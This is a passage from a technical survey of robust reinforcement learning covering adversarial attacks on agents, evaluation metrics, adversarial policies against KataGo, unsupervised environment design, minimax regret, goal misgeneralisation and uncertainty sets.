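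Andam and colleagues rewrote all the methods and changed several of them, so these results, including WocaR-RL's −89, don't show that the older methods' published scores were wrong. To work out which actions an attacker could cause, WocaR's original code used a disturbance of 0.01 on every task. The new version uses the actual limit, which it reaches gradually during training. The original code also left out a weighting of critical states that the WocaR paper describes. All the methods used the same small network and number of training steps, without the extra smoothness penalty that earlier work had added to some of them.

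Some of the older code also had a bug in its search for the worst observation. The search starts at the true observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away. The bug made this noise far too small early in training, when the permitted disturbances were still tiny, so the search hardly moved. Andam and colleagues report that later projects copied the code, including the bug.

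In their own comparison, they used the same attackers to choose the final version of each agent and to report its score, which makes the scores somewhat too favourable. They also trained each method with only three seeds. On Walker2d, the standard deviation of Advis's lowest return is 1,463, so its lead of 531 over PA-ATLA could easily be chance. Advis's lead also depends on the size of the disturbance. On Hopper under Robust SARSA attacks, it beat the smoothness penalty by 2,006 to 1,366 at ε = 0.05, but only by 1,116 to 1,079 at ε = 0.1.

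### Average, minimum or CVaR?

With thousands of results per agent, a tester needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change which agent looks best. In one comparison by Andam and colleagues, five agents each faced 432 attacks. One agent had a better mean and median than another, even though some attacks reduced its performance to almost nothing and no attack reduced the other's that far.

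Suppose 100 attackers test two agents. Agent A earns 4,000 against 97 of them and 200 against the other three. Agent B earns 2,500 against each of them.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,886 | 2,500 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2,860 | 2,500 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1,720 | 2,500 |
| Minimum | 200 | 2,500 |

The same kind of switch occurred on Walker2d, where Advis did better than the smoothness penalty against the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse against larger shares. Andam and colleagues recommend choosing the share to suit the application, and using a small one where rare failures are unacceptable.

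The proportions of attackers come from the tester's list of settings, but that advice treats the attackers as a random sample of what the agent will face. If the tester adds 100 attackers that harm neither agent, Agent A's CVaR over the worst 5% rises from 1,720 to 2,860 and A overtakes B, although neither agent has changed. Splitting one world into two had the same effect on the equal-probability rule.

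The minimum doesn't have this problem, because adding harmless attackers can't raise it. It is also the only one of these scores that measures what a maximin policy is meant to maximise. But it depends on a single attacker, so it is more sensitive to chance and to whether the tester found the right settings. For an agent that has to withstand a deliberate opponent, the minimum seems the better main score, with CVaR as a useful check on whether one lucky attack accounts for it. If the disturbances come from worn sensors and bad weather, an average weighted by how often they occur may be more informative than either.

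### Go

Go is a two-player zero-sum game with exact rules, so we know every move the opponent may make. KataGo, an open-source program, learned the game mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. If self-play had brought it close to an equilibrium, no opponent could beat it consistently.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat the Go program KataGo, which stayed fixed while the opponent learned from playing it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. If the players draw colours at random, perfect play gives each side half the wins, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

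Human amateurs could beat the opponent, but it won against KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The second defence alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, much as ATLA does. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

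Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. These attackers won about 90% of games against the version trained on extra positions and about 80% against each of the others. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning to judge such groups correctly, and testing with only the old attackers would not have revealed this.

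## Would minimising regret be a better target than the worst case?

The adversaries in these tests could push a robot, change its mass or falsify its observations. An adversary that designs the whole environment can keep the return low more simply, by making the task impossible. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one learner to lay out a small maze and rewarded it for lowering the return of an agent that had to find the goal. It built mazes with no path to the goal. Every policy earns the same return in such a maze, so an agent practising there learns nothing.

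Something similar happened on the one-legged hopper. Over the first 300 rounds of training, Dennis and colleagues let the adversary's force grow until it matched the robot's strength. The robot's return then fell to zero and stayed there.

An adversary that designs tasks to maximise the agent's regret gets no reward for building impossible ones. Regret in a maze is the best return any policy could earn there minus the agent's own return, so it is zero when the goal is out of reach. In a small example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy earns 0 in both of two worlds, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects the policy that always earns 0, because the other's worst return is −1. But that policy's largest regret is 100 and the other's is only 1, so minimax regret selects the policy that can earn 100.

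### A student and a level-maker

Dennis and colleagues call the general problem *unsupervised environment design*. The developer supplies an environment with free settings, such as the positions of walls, and a program called the level-maker chooses the settings on which the agent, called the student, practises. A level is one complete choice of settings. Each way of choosing levels corresponds to a classical decision rule. Uniformly random levels correspond to assigning equal probabilities, levels that minimise the student's return to maximin, and levels that maximise its regret to minimax regret.

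The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second student called the antagonist. Both students attempt each level several times, and the estimated regret is

(the antagonist's best return) − (the student's average return).

The program rewards the level-maker and the antagonist for raising this number and the student for lowering it.

The level-maker then has a reason to start with easy levels. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and γ is 0.9. An antagonist gets a discounted return of 0.59 for solving a maze in 5 steps and 0.12 for solving one in 20. If the student fails both mazes, the shorter one gives higher regret. Once the student can solve it, the regret falls to zero and the level-maker has to find a harder maze.

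Dennis and colleagues tested the trained students on hand-designed mazes. PAIRED's students solved one of the hardest in 40% of trials and another in 18%. Students trained against a return-minimising level-maker solved the same two in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random levels solved neither.

The antagonist's skill limits how accurately PAIRED can estimate regret. If neither student can solve a level, PAIRED estimates its regret as zero, as it would for an impossible level. The level-maker is also hard to train because it places dozens of objects before it receives a score.

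Later methods mostly replaced the trained level-maker with a search. Prioritised level replay (PLR), from 2021, generates levels at random, estimates the student's regret on each, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for further practice. A "robust" version updates the student only on levels from the buffer. ACCEL, from 2022, also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED can match these methods after changes that include a bonus for randomness. But *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that trained level-makers still tend to do worse than replay.

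### What an equilibrium would guarantee

At the right kind of equilibrium, PAIRED's student has a minimax-regret policy. This student solves every level that can be solved if the spread in reward among successes and the spread among failures are each smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. For example, suppose every success earns between 80 and 100 and every failure between 0 and 20. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a regret of at most 20 on any level. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least 60 there, so it can't be the minimax-regret policy.

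Maximising the average return offers no such assurance. In another of Dennis and colleagues' examples, one policy succeeds in all five possible worlds and earns 75. Five other policies average 80 when the worlds are equally likely, but none of them succeeds in every world. Whatever prior the designer chooses, at least one of those five policies averages 80 or more, so maximising the average never selects the policy that always succeeds.

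The guarantee assumes that a single policy can succeed on every solvable level. No such policy exists if the student reaches a fork, can't tell which branch leads to the goal, and can't turn back.

It also depends on the kind of equilibrium. PAIRED has three learners, and they can be in equilibrium without having learned anything. Suppose the level-maker always builds an impossible maze and neither student can solve any maze. Neither student gains by changing alone, because the maze is impossible. The level-maker doesn't gain either, because both students would also fail on a solvable maze. To rule this out, Dennis and colleagues require that the level-maker and the antagonist could not do better by changing *together*, although the two learn separately in training.

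Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, doubt that PAIRED reaches an equilibrium in practice. Dennis and colleagues assume in their analysis that the student chooses from a finite list of deterministic policies, but PAIRED trains neural networks, which makes the optimisation problem non-convex. Non-convexity also stopped RARL's learners from converging.

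Monette and colleagues simplify the level-maker's side instead. Their level-maker only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of levels, and it receives a bonus of α times the entropy of those probabilities. Its best reply to the current student weights each level in proportion to exp(regret/α). For example, if two levels have regrets of 0.8 and 0.2, and α = 0.2, the first level gets 95% of the practice. If the level-maker learns much faster than the student, training provably reaches a policy where the gradient is close to zero.

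This result is weaker than it may sound. A robot that has learned to stand still can also be stuck at a zero gradient, and the policy in question may have appeared at any point in training. The bonus also softens minimax regret into a weighted compromise across levels. Monette and colleagues dropped some of the proof's assumptions in their experiments because the method worked better without them.

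### Estimating regret without the best policy

Replay methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the student's own episodes. One common estimate, MaxMC, takes the highest return the student has achieved on a level, subtracts its critic's predicted return at each step of an episode, and averages the differences. Another, positive value loss, averages the amount by which outcomes exceed the critic's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero.

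Both estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a student always solves a certain level and earns 1, but its critic predicts only 0.6. MaxMC scores the level 0.4, although the true regret is zero. On another level, which is solvable but which the student has never solved, the highest return so far is 0. If the critic predicts 0.1, MaxMC scores that level −0.1, although the true regret is close to 1. The program then replays the level the student has already mastered.

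Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found this pattern in practice. They built a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates by laser range readings, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with how often the student solved it. MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate but not with learnability, which they define as p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was very noisy. The student's average success rate on levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers was between 84% and 97%, so much of its practice was on levels where it had little left to learn.

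The problem seems to be the estimates of regret rather than regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues restricted training to solvable levels and scored each one by 1 − p, which is close to its true regret, the students did as well as any in the comparison. Without the restriction, the same score did badly because every impossible level gets the maximum score of 1.

Their own method, Sampling for Learnability, trains on the levels with the highest learnability, p(1 − p). It no longer approximates minimax regret, because a solvable level that the student always fails has the largest possible regret but zero learnability, the same as an impossible level. Even so, it produced more robust students than PLR, ACCEL or random levels. To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, selected the ones on which each student did worst, and ran new episodes on them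 to remove the effect of bad luck. Sampling for Learnability requires a deterministic environment and a task that ends in either success or failure.

Monette and colleagues later found a case where regret did better. In a maze environment where they could compute regret exactly, their method with regret as the score far outperformed every alternative, including the versions that used learnability, on the hardest solvable levels. On a more varied set of tasks without exact regret, their method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability.

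A student can stop improving even when regret is measured exactly. At the fork with the hidden goal, the student can do no better than guess, so its regret stays at ½ however long it trains. A level-maker that maximises regret keeps choosing that fork over an ordinary maze where the regret is 0.3 and practice would help. Beukman and colleagues described this stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Their refinement keeps the smallest possible maximum regret but also requires the student to do well on the levels where regret can still fall. This resembles breaking ties under maximin by comparing the next-worst worlds.

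Mead and colleagues' 2026 estimate, called maximised negative advantage, is based on opportunities that the student had and lost. Suppose the critic values the starting position at 0.3 and the position after the student picks up a key at 0.8, but the student then fails to find the door. If the environment has no randomness and the critic is accurate, some policy could repeat the same moves up to the key and earn 0.8 from there, so the regret at the start is at least 0.5, ignoring discounting. Unlike MaxMC, this estimate can be high on a level where the student has never earned a high return.

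But if the critic is too optimistic, impossible levels also get high scores. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level with a success rate of zero, which also removes solvable levels that are still too hard for the student.

They combine the estimate with a level-maker that builds each maze while the student explores it. The level-maker gets feedback at every step instead of one score at the end, and it doesn't waste effort on rooms the student never sees. They report that the new estimate improved every method they tried it with, and that the combination outperformed earlier methods by the widest margin in large environments, where random generation rarely produces difficult levels. However, this level-maker also moves after the student, so at the hidden fork it can put the goal behind whichever branch the student didn't take. Guessing then fails every time instead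 of half the time.

### The corner or the cheese

Minimising regret may also help with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead, and nobody will notice until the cheese is somewhere else.

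Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call "go to the corner" a proxy goal. On a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. On a *distinguishing* level, some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than C. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

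Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. If training is accurate only to within ε, and α is at most ε, it may end at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment but falls more than βC short on the true goal. Ignoring the cheese on a share α of the levels lowers the average return by at most α, which is within the training error. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

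Their second theorem concerns minimax regret. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a perfect policy would have no regret on any level. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of zero therefore falls at most ε short of a perfect policy in deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets. If the level-maker is imperfect, the bound weakens in proportion to its error.

Both theorems use the same ε, but an error of 0.01 on the worst level is much harder to achieve than an error of 0.01 on average. With perfect training, maximising the average would also send the mouse to the cheese, as long as every kind of level had some chance of appearing. Minimising regret has an advantage because a rare level counts fully as soon as the level-maker finds it. The reward must also be correct on those rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

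Maximin doesn't have the same protection. If the best policy earns only 0.1 on one very long maze, a policy that earns 0.1 on every maze also satisfies maximin, even if it mostly ignores the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share needed for agents trained with domain randomisation to pursue the true goal.

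| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

In the third world, the ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

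They compared domain randomisation with robust PLR and ACCEL, each with two estimates of regret. One estimate uses the highest return the student has had on the level, as MaxMC does. The other uses the true best return, which a separate program computes by solving the maze. In the corner world, all the regret-based agents went to the cheese when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the true best return was highly robust in all three worlds whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. The regret-based agents did well because their level-makers usually chose distinguishing levels far more often during training than random sampling would have.

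With every method except one version of ACCEL, agents pursued the proxy goal when the share of distinguishing levels was too low. Robust PLR can replay a distinguishing level only after random sampling has produced one. ACCEL had the same limitation in the main tests because its edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution.

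In keys and chests, ACCEL with the ordinary estimate did worse than domain randomisation. With only three chests to open, a student rarely earns a high return by luck, so its best return so far was well below what was possible, and the levels it most needed seemed to have little regret. This hurt ACCEL more than robust PLR because ACCEL is freer to pursue high scores.

### Patrols in a Ugandan park

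*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) computes regret by comparing policies with each other. In the problem it studies, rangers divide limited patrol effort among one-kilometre squares of a park so that as much wildlife as possible survives to the end of the season. They know only a range for how attractive each square is to poachers.

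Xu and colleagues built their simulator from seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 GPS points from patrols. They found that more patrolling in a square reduced later poaching there but increased it in neighbouring squares. Because a patrol affects poaching in later months, planning patrols is a sequential decision problem.

Their method, MIRROR, adds one best response at a time to each side's list, as PSRO does, but uses regret as the payoff. One search trains a patrol policy against the current mixture of poaching conditions. The other looks for conditions, together with a patrol policy suited to them, that give the current mixture of patrols the highest regret. This second search is harder because changing the conditions may also change which policy is best. MIRROR would come within any chosen error of minimax regret in a finite number of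 rounds if both searches were exact, but they aren't. Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one set of conditions sometimes did worse under those conditions than a policy trained for others, so they added policies trained under slightly altered conditions. They stopped after ten rounds to save time.

MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting the researchers tried, and its advantage grew as the planning period lengthened. The alternatives included a policy for the midpoint of each range and two versions of RARL, one with an adversary that maximised regret. However, the researchers measured regret on the matrix of policies and conditions that MIRROR builds, and MIRROR chooses its patrols to do well on that matrix. The measured regret is also likely to be too low, because the best policy in the matrix may be worse than the best possible one, and the matrix may leave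 out the worst conditions. A measured worst-case return is affected only by the missing conditions.

### Losses that can't be undone

Minimax regret treats a missed opportunity and a loss as the same kind of shortfall, which is a problem when the loss is permanent. Suppose the delivery robot can cross a frozen river or stay on the bank. If it crosses, it earns 20 when the ice is thick, but sinks and loses L when the ice is thin. Staying earns 0 either way. Maximin keeps the robot on the bank for any L above zero. The largest possible regret is 20 for staying and L for crossing, so under minimax regret a robot that can't randomise crosses whenever L is below 20. Dennis and colleagues' guarantee also stops applying once L reaches 20, because the payoffs from sinking and staying put are then too far apart to count as similar failures.

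Randomising doesn't make the robot safe. The mixture with the smallest maximum regret crosses with probability 20/(20 + L), which is one in ten at L = 180 and above zero for any finite L.

A defender of regret can reply that if L accurately measures the loss of the robot, a one-in-ten risk of losing it is worth taking for the chance of 20. But designers often can't put a figure on a permanent loss, and if they set L too low, the robot crosses too often. As long as they judge sinking to be worse than staying, maximin gives the same answer however wrong the figure is.

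That advantage disappears if the set includes a flood that destroys the robot wherever it is, because every policy then has the same worst case. The case for maximin is therefore strongest when every world in the set has some way to avoid the loss. A designer could then use both rules, first excluding every policy that risks the loss in any of those worlds and then minimising regret among the rest.

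## How large should the set of possible worlds be, and what if the truth lies outside it?

Maximin and minimax regret both take the set of possible worlds as given, but engineers rarely know which worlds to include. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes choosing this set as the main challenge of robust optimisation, because the set has to keep the problem tractable without making the solution too cautious.

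### Balls around a best guess

Designers often draw the set as a ball around the nominal model, containing every model within some radius. They have to choose how to measure distance as well as how far out to go. Let p be the nominal distribution over next states after some action, and q another distribution. The common measures are:

- *Total variation*, ½ Σ |q(s) − p(s)|, which is the amount of probability that nature must move to turn p into q.
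- *Relative entropy*, which Hansen and Sargent's rule and DR-SAC also use.
- *Chi-square*, Σ (q(s) − p(s))²/p(s), which charges heavily for making a rare outcome common.
- *Wasserstein distance*, the lowest cost of moving the probability, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance between the states.

Relative-entropy and chi-square balls, like CVaR, can only reweight outcomes that the nominal model contains. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) points out that total-variation and Wasserstein balls can also add new outcomes. A total-variation ball of radius 0.05 allows a 5% chance of a fall into a canal even when the robot is a kilometre from the water. A Wasserstein ball of the same radius, with distance measured in metres, allows a 5% chance of a fall if the water is one metre away and 0.5% if it is ten metres away.

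### The price of robustness

Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel in three ways. On the towpath it earns 20 with nominal probability 0.95, and otherwise it slides into the canal and loses 20. On the street it earns 16 with nominal probability 0.9, and otherwise it arrives late and earns 6. Putting the parcel on a tram always earns 12. The makers are sure of these outcomes but not of their probabilities. With a total-variation radius of σ, the worst case shifts probability σ from the better outcome to the worse one, which lowers the nominal average by σ times the gap between the outcomes.

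| Radius | Towpath | Street | Tram | Maximin choice | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 15 | 12 | Towpath | 0 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 14.5 | 12 | Towpath | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 13 | 12 | Street | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 11 | 12 | Tram | 6 |

The *price of robustness* is the nominal return that the robot gives up by following the robust policy. The phrase is the title of a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. Here the loss rises abruptly at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 and stays constant between them.

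At exactly 0.3, the street and the tram both guarantee 12, so maximin ranks them equally. The street earns more than 12 under every other model in the set, and choosing it means giving up 3 instead of 6. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) generalizes this tie-breaker by choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one that also does as well as possible when the true model is not the worst case. Such a policy always exists when the set is s-rectangular, and finding it takes only slightly more computation than robust value iteration.

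The effect of a radius depends on the distance used to measure it. At a radius of 0.1, the towpath and the street tie under total variation. Relative entropy allows the chance of a fall to rise from 0.05 to 0.17, which makes the street better, while chi-square allows it to rise only to 0.12, which makes the towpath better.

If the makers choose a total-variation radius of 0.05 but the true chance of a fall is 0.25, the robot takes the towpath, which guarantees an average reward of 16 within the set, and gets an average of 10. Outside the set, each further 0.01 of distance can reduce the average reward by 0.4 on the towpath but only 0.1 on the street. Maximin ignores this difference because it compares the routes only by their worst case within the set.

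### Drawing the set from data

Records of past trips can suggest a radius. Suppose the robot has used each road 100 times, fallen into the canal on 5 of the towpath trips and arrived late on 10 of the street trips. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, the true chance of the bad outcome on a given road is at most √(ln 20 / 2n) above the observed frequency, with 95% confidence, where n is the number of trips on that road. This gives a radius of 0.12 after 100 trips, and the robot should take the street. After 1,000 trips on each road with the same frequencies, the radius is 0.04, and the robot should take the towpath.

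A Bayesian would start with a prior over the possible models, update it on the trips, and use a *credible region*, a set that holds, say, 95% of the updated probability. With a uniform prior, after the 100 trips, the chance of a fall is below 0.10 and the chance of arriving late is below 0.16, each with 95% probability. The worst cases are then about 16 for the towpath and 14 for the street, so the same data now favour the towpath. Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality being loose for rare events, and little of it from the prior.

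Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed a rule that skips the set. Their *percentile criterion* is

max over π and y of y, subject to Prob( R(π, P) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the agent's beliefs about P. The result is a policy together with a return y that it fails to reach with probability at most δ. This is value at risk applied to doubt about the model. Within each model the robot still averages over its luck.

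If a set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, its worst-case return is a valid lower bound y, but it can be much lower than necessary. Suppose a trip has 100 crossings. The makers believe that the expected delay at each is about 1 minute, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that their errors at different crossings are independent and normally distributed. With 95% probability, the expected total is then below 103.3 minutes. A set that limits each crossing separately and contains all 100 true values with 95% probability must allow up to 1.66 minutes at each. In the worst case, every crossing reaches that limit, and the total is 166 minutes.

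The percentile problem is NP-hard in general. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Delage and Mannor's substitute, a formula whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(δN), where N is the number of observations of the least-tried action in the least-visited state. A single rarely tried action can therefore make the guarantee too weak to be useful. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead approximates the criterion with rectangular sets, which brings back some of the caution in the crossing example.

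Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use several nested sets, each with its own confidence level. If the makers are 80% sure that the chance of a fall is at most 0.1 and certain that it is at most 0.5, the inner set's worst return of 16 gets a weight of 0.8 and the outer set's worst return of 0 gets a weight of 0.2. The towpath's worst expected return is then 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 0 = 12.8.

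All these methods measure sampling error, so they can't show how far the simulator's odds are from those on the real street. A million trips in the simulator would shrink the radius almost to zero around the simulator's odds, even if those odds were wrong.

### How much data does robust learning need?

Theorists usually study this question by letting the program draw as many next states as it likes from the nominal model. The measure is the total number of draws needed to find a policy within ε of the best. For ordinary learning with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, it is roughly

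S·A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. The answer for robust learning depends on the distance. The table compares the two at γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, on the same rough scale.

| Distance | Draws needed, relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|
| Total variation | About a tenth |
| Chi-square | 11 to 33 times |
| Relative entropy, rarest outcome 1 in 1,000 | 11 to 350 times |

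The figure for total variation comes from a bound in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), which also gives a matching lower bound. Robust learning is easier here because nature can send the robot to the worst state with probability 0.1 at every step. The advantage of a good position then lasts about 10 steps instead of 100, and errors in the model have less time to add up.

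Rare outcomes matter when the set of possible worlds is a relative-entropy ball, because nature can make them much more likely. With a radius of 0.1, it can raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.037, so the program needs a good estimate of the original probability. But if the program estimates probabilities from 100 sampled next states, there is a 90% chance that the outcome never appears in the sample, and every distribution in the ball then gives it probability zero.

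*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves the bounds behind the relative-entropy row. The best earlier upper bound would have given about 100,000 times the ordinary amount of data, instead of 350 times. The paper also shows that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning when the radius is very small, and that it needs only about S·A/p draws, however accurate the policy must be, once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive nominal probability. At that point nature can make any possible outcome certain, so the program needs only a list of the possible outcomes. For p = 0.001, this happens at a radius of 6.9.

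Lu and colleagues' bounds apply to the long-run average reward rather than a discounted return. They cover total variation, Wasserstein distance, relative entropy and a family that includes chi-square, for both kinds of rectangularity. The number of draws their method needs is proportional to 1/p for estimating the best robust average and to 1/p² for finding a policy that nearly achieves it. With relative entropy, the radius must also be small enough that nature can't remove a possible transition, since that could make some states unreachable from others.

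### A target instead of a radius

A designer who can't justify a radius may still know what return the robot needs. *Robust satisficing* fixes a target τ and looks for the policy that survives the greatest error in the model:

max over π of the largest σ at which the worst-case return of π is still at least τ.

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory uses this rule. Suppose the robot must earn 13 a trip to cover its costs. The towpath meets that target up to a total-variation radius of 0.125 and the street up to 0.2, while the tram never does, so the robot takes the street. It would take the towpath if the target were 15, and send the parcel by tram if the target were 12.

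The street is also the maximin choice at a radius of 0.2, so the rule is maximin in reverse, with the owner specifying the return and calculating the radius from it. Somebody still has to judge whether 0.2 is large enough, and this version gives no guarantee if the true model is further away.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, use a version without an edge. It looks for the policy with the smallest k such that

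R(π, P) ≥ τ − k · (distance of P from the nominal model)

for every P. With τ = 13, k is 7.8 for the street and 34.7 for the towpath. If the true model turns out to be 0.3 away, the street still earns at least 10.7. This is the gradual decline that maximin overlooked, although it covers only outcomes on the makers' list. A bridge that nobody knew could close is outside the set at any distance.

### Enlarging the radius during training

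A large radius can also make training fail. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start from a small relative-entropy ball and let the agent's progress decide how fast it grows. The worst-case formula that DR-SAC maximises contains a number β, which turns out to measure the cost of more robustness. If the radius ε rises slightly, the worst-case return falls at a rate of γ/(1 − γ) times the average β. After each round of training, the program sets

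ε ← ε − λ · [ γ/(1 − γ) · (average β) + 2α(ε − ε_max) ]

where ε_max is the radius that the designer finally wants, λ is a step size and α sets the pace. The radius grows slowly while robustness is expensive and faster once it is cheap.

It can also stop early. With γ = 0.99, α = 1 and an average β of 0.001, the bracket reaches zero when ε is still about 0.05 below ε_max. The convergence theorem contains a matching error term that longer training doesn't remove.

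Satheesh and colleagues trained agents on four MuJoCo tasks and tested them with sensor noise, random actions and altered physics absent from training. They report returns 24.1% higher on average than with fixed or simpler schedules. The table shows their results on Hopper with PPO, when each physics setting could be off by up to the stated percentage.

| Training | Up to 10% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|
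| Ordinary | 1,083 | 416 |
| Fixed high radius | 529 | 267 |
| Growing radius | 1,280 | 474 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the agents trained at a fixed high radius did worse than ordinary agents under every disturbance in the PPO tests. Training may have failed, or it may have worked and produced a very cautious policy. Such a maximin policy could do badly on these tests because they measured average returns under random disturbances. The growing radius succeeded, which suggests that training failed at the fixed radius, but only if the growing radius ended close to the fixed one.

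A curriculum changes how the agent reaches the final set of possible worlds but does not settle what that set should contain. The gains under unfamiliar disturbances suggest that some of the benefit carries over to worlds outside the set, though no theorem guarantees this.

### A speed limit for nature

Some sets are too large because they let the world change too fast. Under rectangularity, a pendulum's mass can be different at every step. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, limit the change instead. If ψ_t stands for the simulator's settings at step t, nature must satisfy

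‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L.

This is like GRAD's limit on reversing winds, but it applies to the environment's settings, which can still reach any value in their range.

The state of the problem now has to include ψ, because its current value limits what nature can choose next. If the agent can observe ψ, there is a Bellman equation that can be solved by repeated substitution. Usually it can't, so Zouitine and colleagues also trained agents that see the previous state and action as a clue to ψ, and agents that see only the current state. For these two types, they prove only a bound on how fast the worst-case return can change over time, and the bound is weak. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities that shift by 0.001 per step, it allows a change of 99 after ten steps, although no return can exceed 100.

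They tested the idea on five MuJoCo tasks with three uncertain settings each, all scaled from 0 to 1. L was 0.001, so a setting takes at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. They added the limit to RARL and M2TD3, trained every agent for 5 million steps with ten seeds, and then trained a new speed-limited adversary against each finished agent for another 5 million steps. They also ran the agents on a grid of 1,000 fixed combinations of settings. The table shows scores averaged over the tasks, on a scale where plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

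| Method | Slowly moving adversary | Worst fixed setting | Average fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with speed limit | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

The agents in this table saw only the current state. Adding the speed limit to M2TD3 greatly raised its return against a slow adversary and barely changed its average return in the worst fixed setting. The gain can't come just from knowing more about the settings, because an M2TD3 agent that observed ψ but trained without the limit scored only 1.39 against the slow adversary. Speed-limited RARL scored slightly lower overall than domain randomisation and lost to it on four of the five tasks, although Zouitine and colleagues state that their agents outperformed domain randomisation.

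Speed-limited M2TD3 failed on Ant, which the averages don't show. In the worst fixed setting, it scored −0.06, no better than an agent with no robust training. A setting that never changes is within any speed limit, so the limit doesn't protect a robot that starts in a bad world and stays there.

The environment may also change faster than the designer assumed. Zouitine and colleagues let its settings change at random by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the training limit, and their agents still did better than those trained by standard methods. But random changes are much milder than those an adversary would choose, so the result doesn't show how the agents would do against a fast adversary.

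### Learning which set holds

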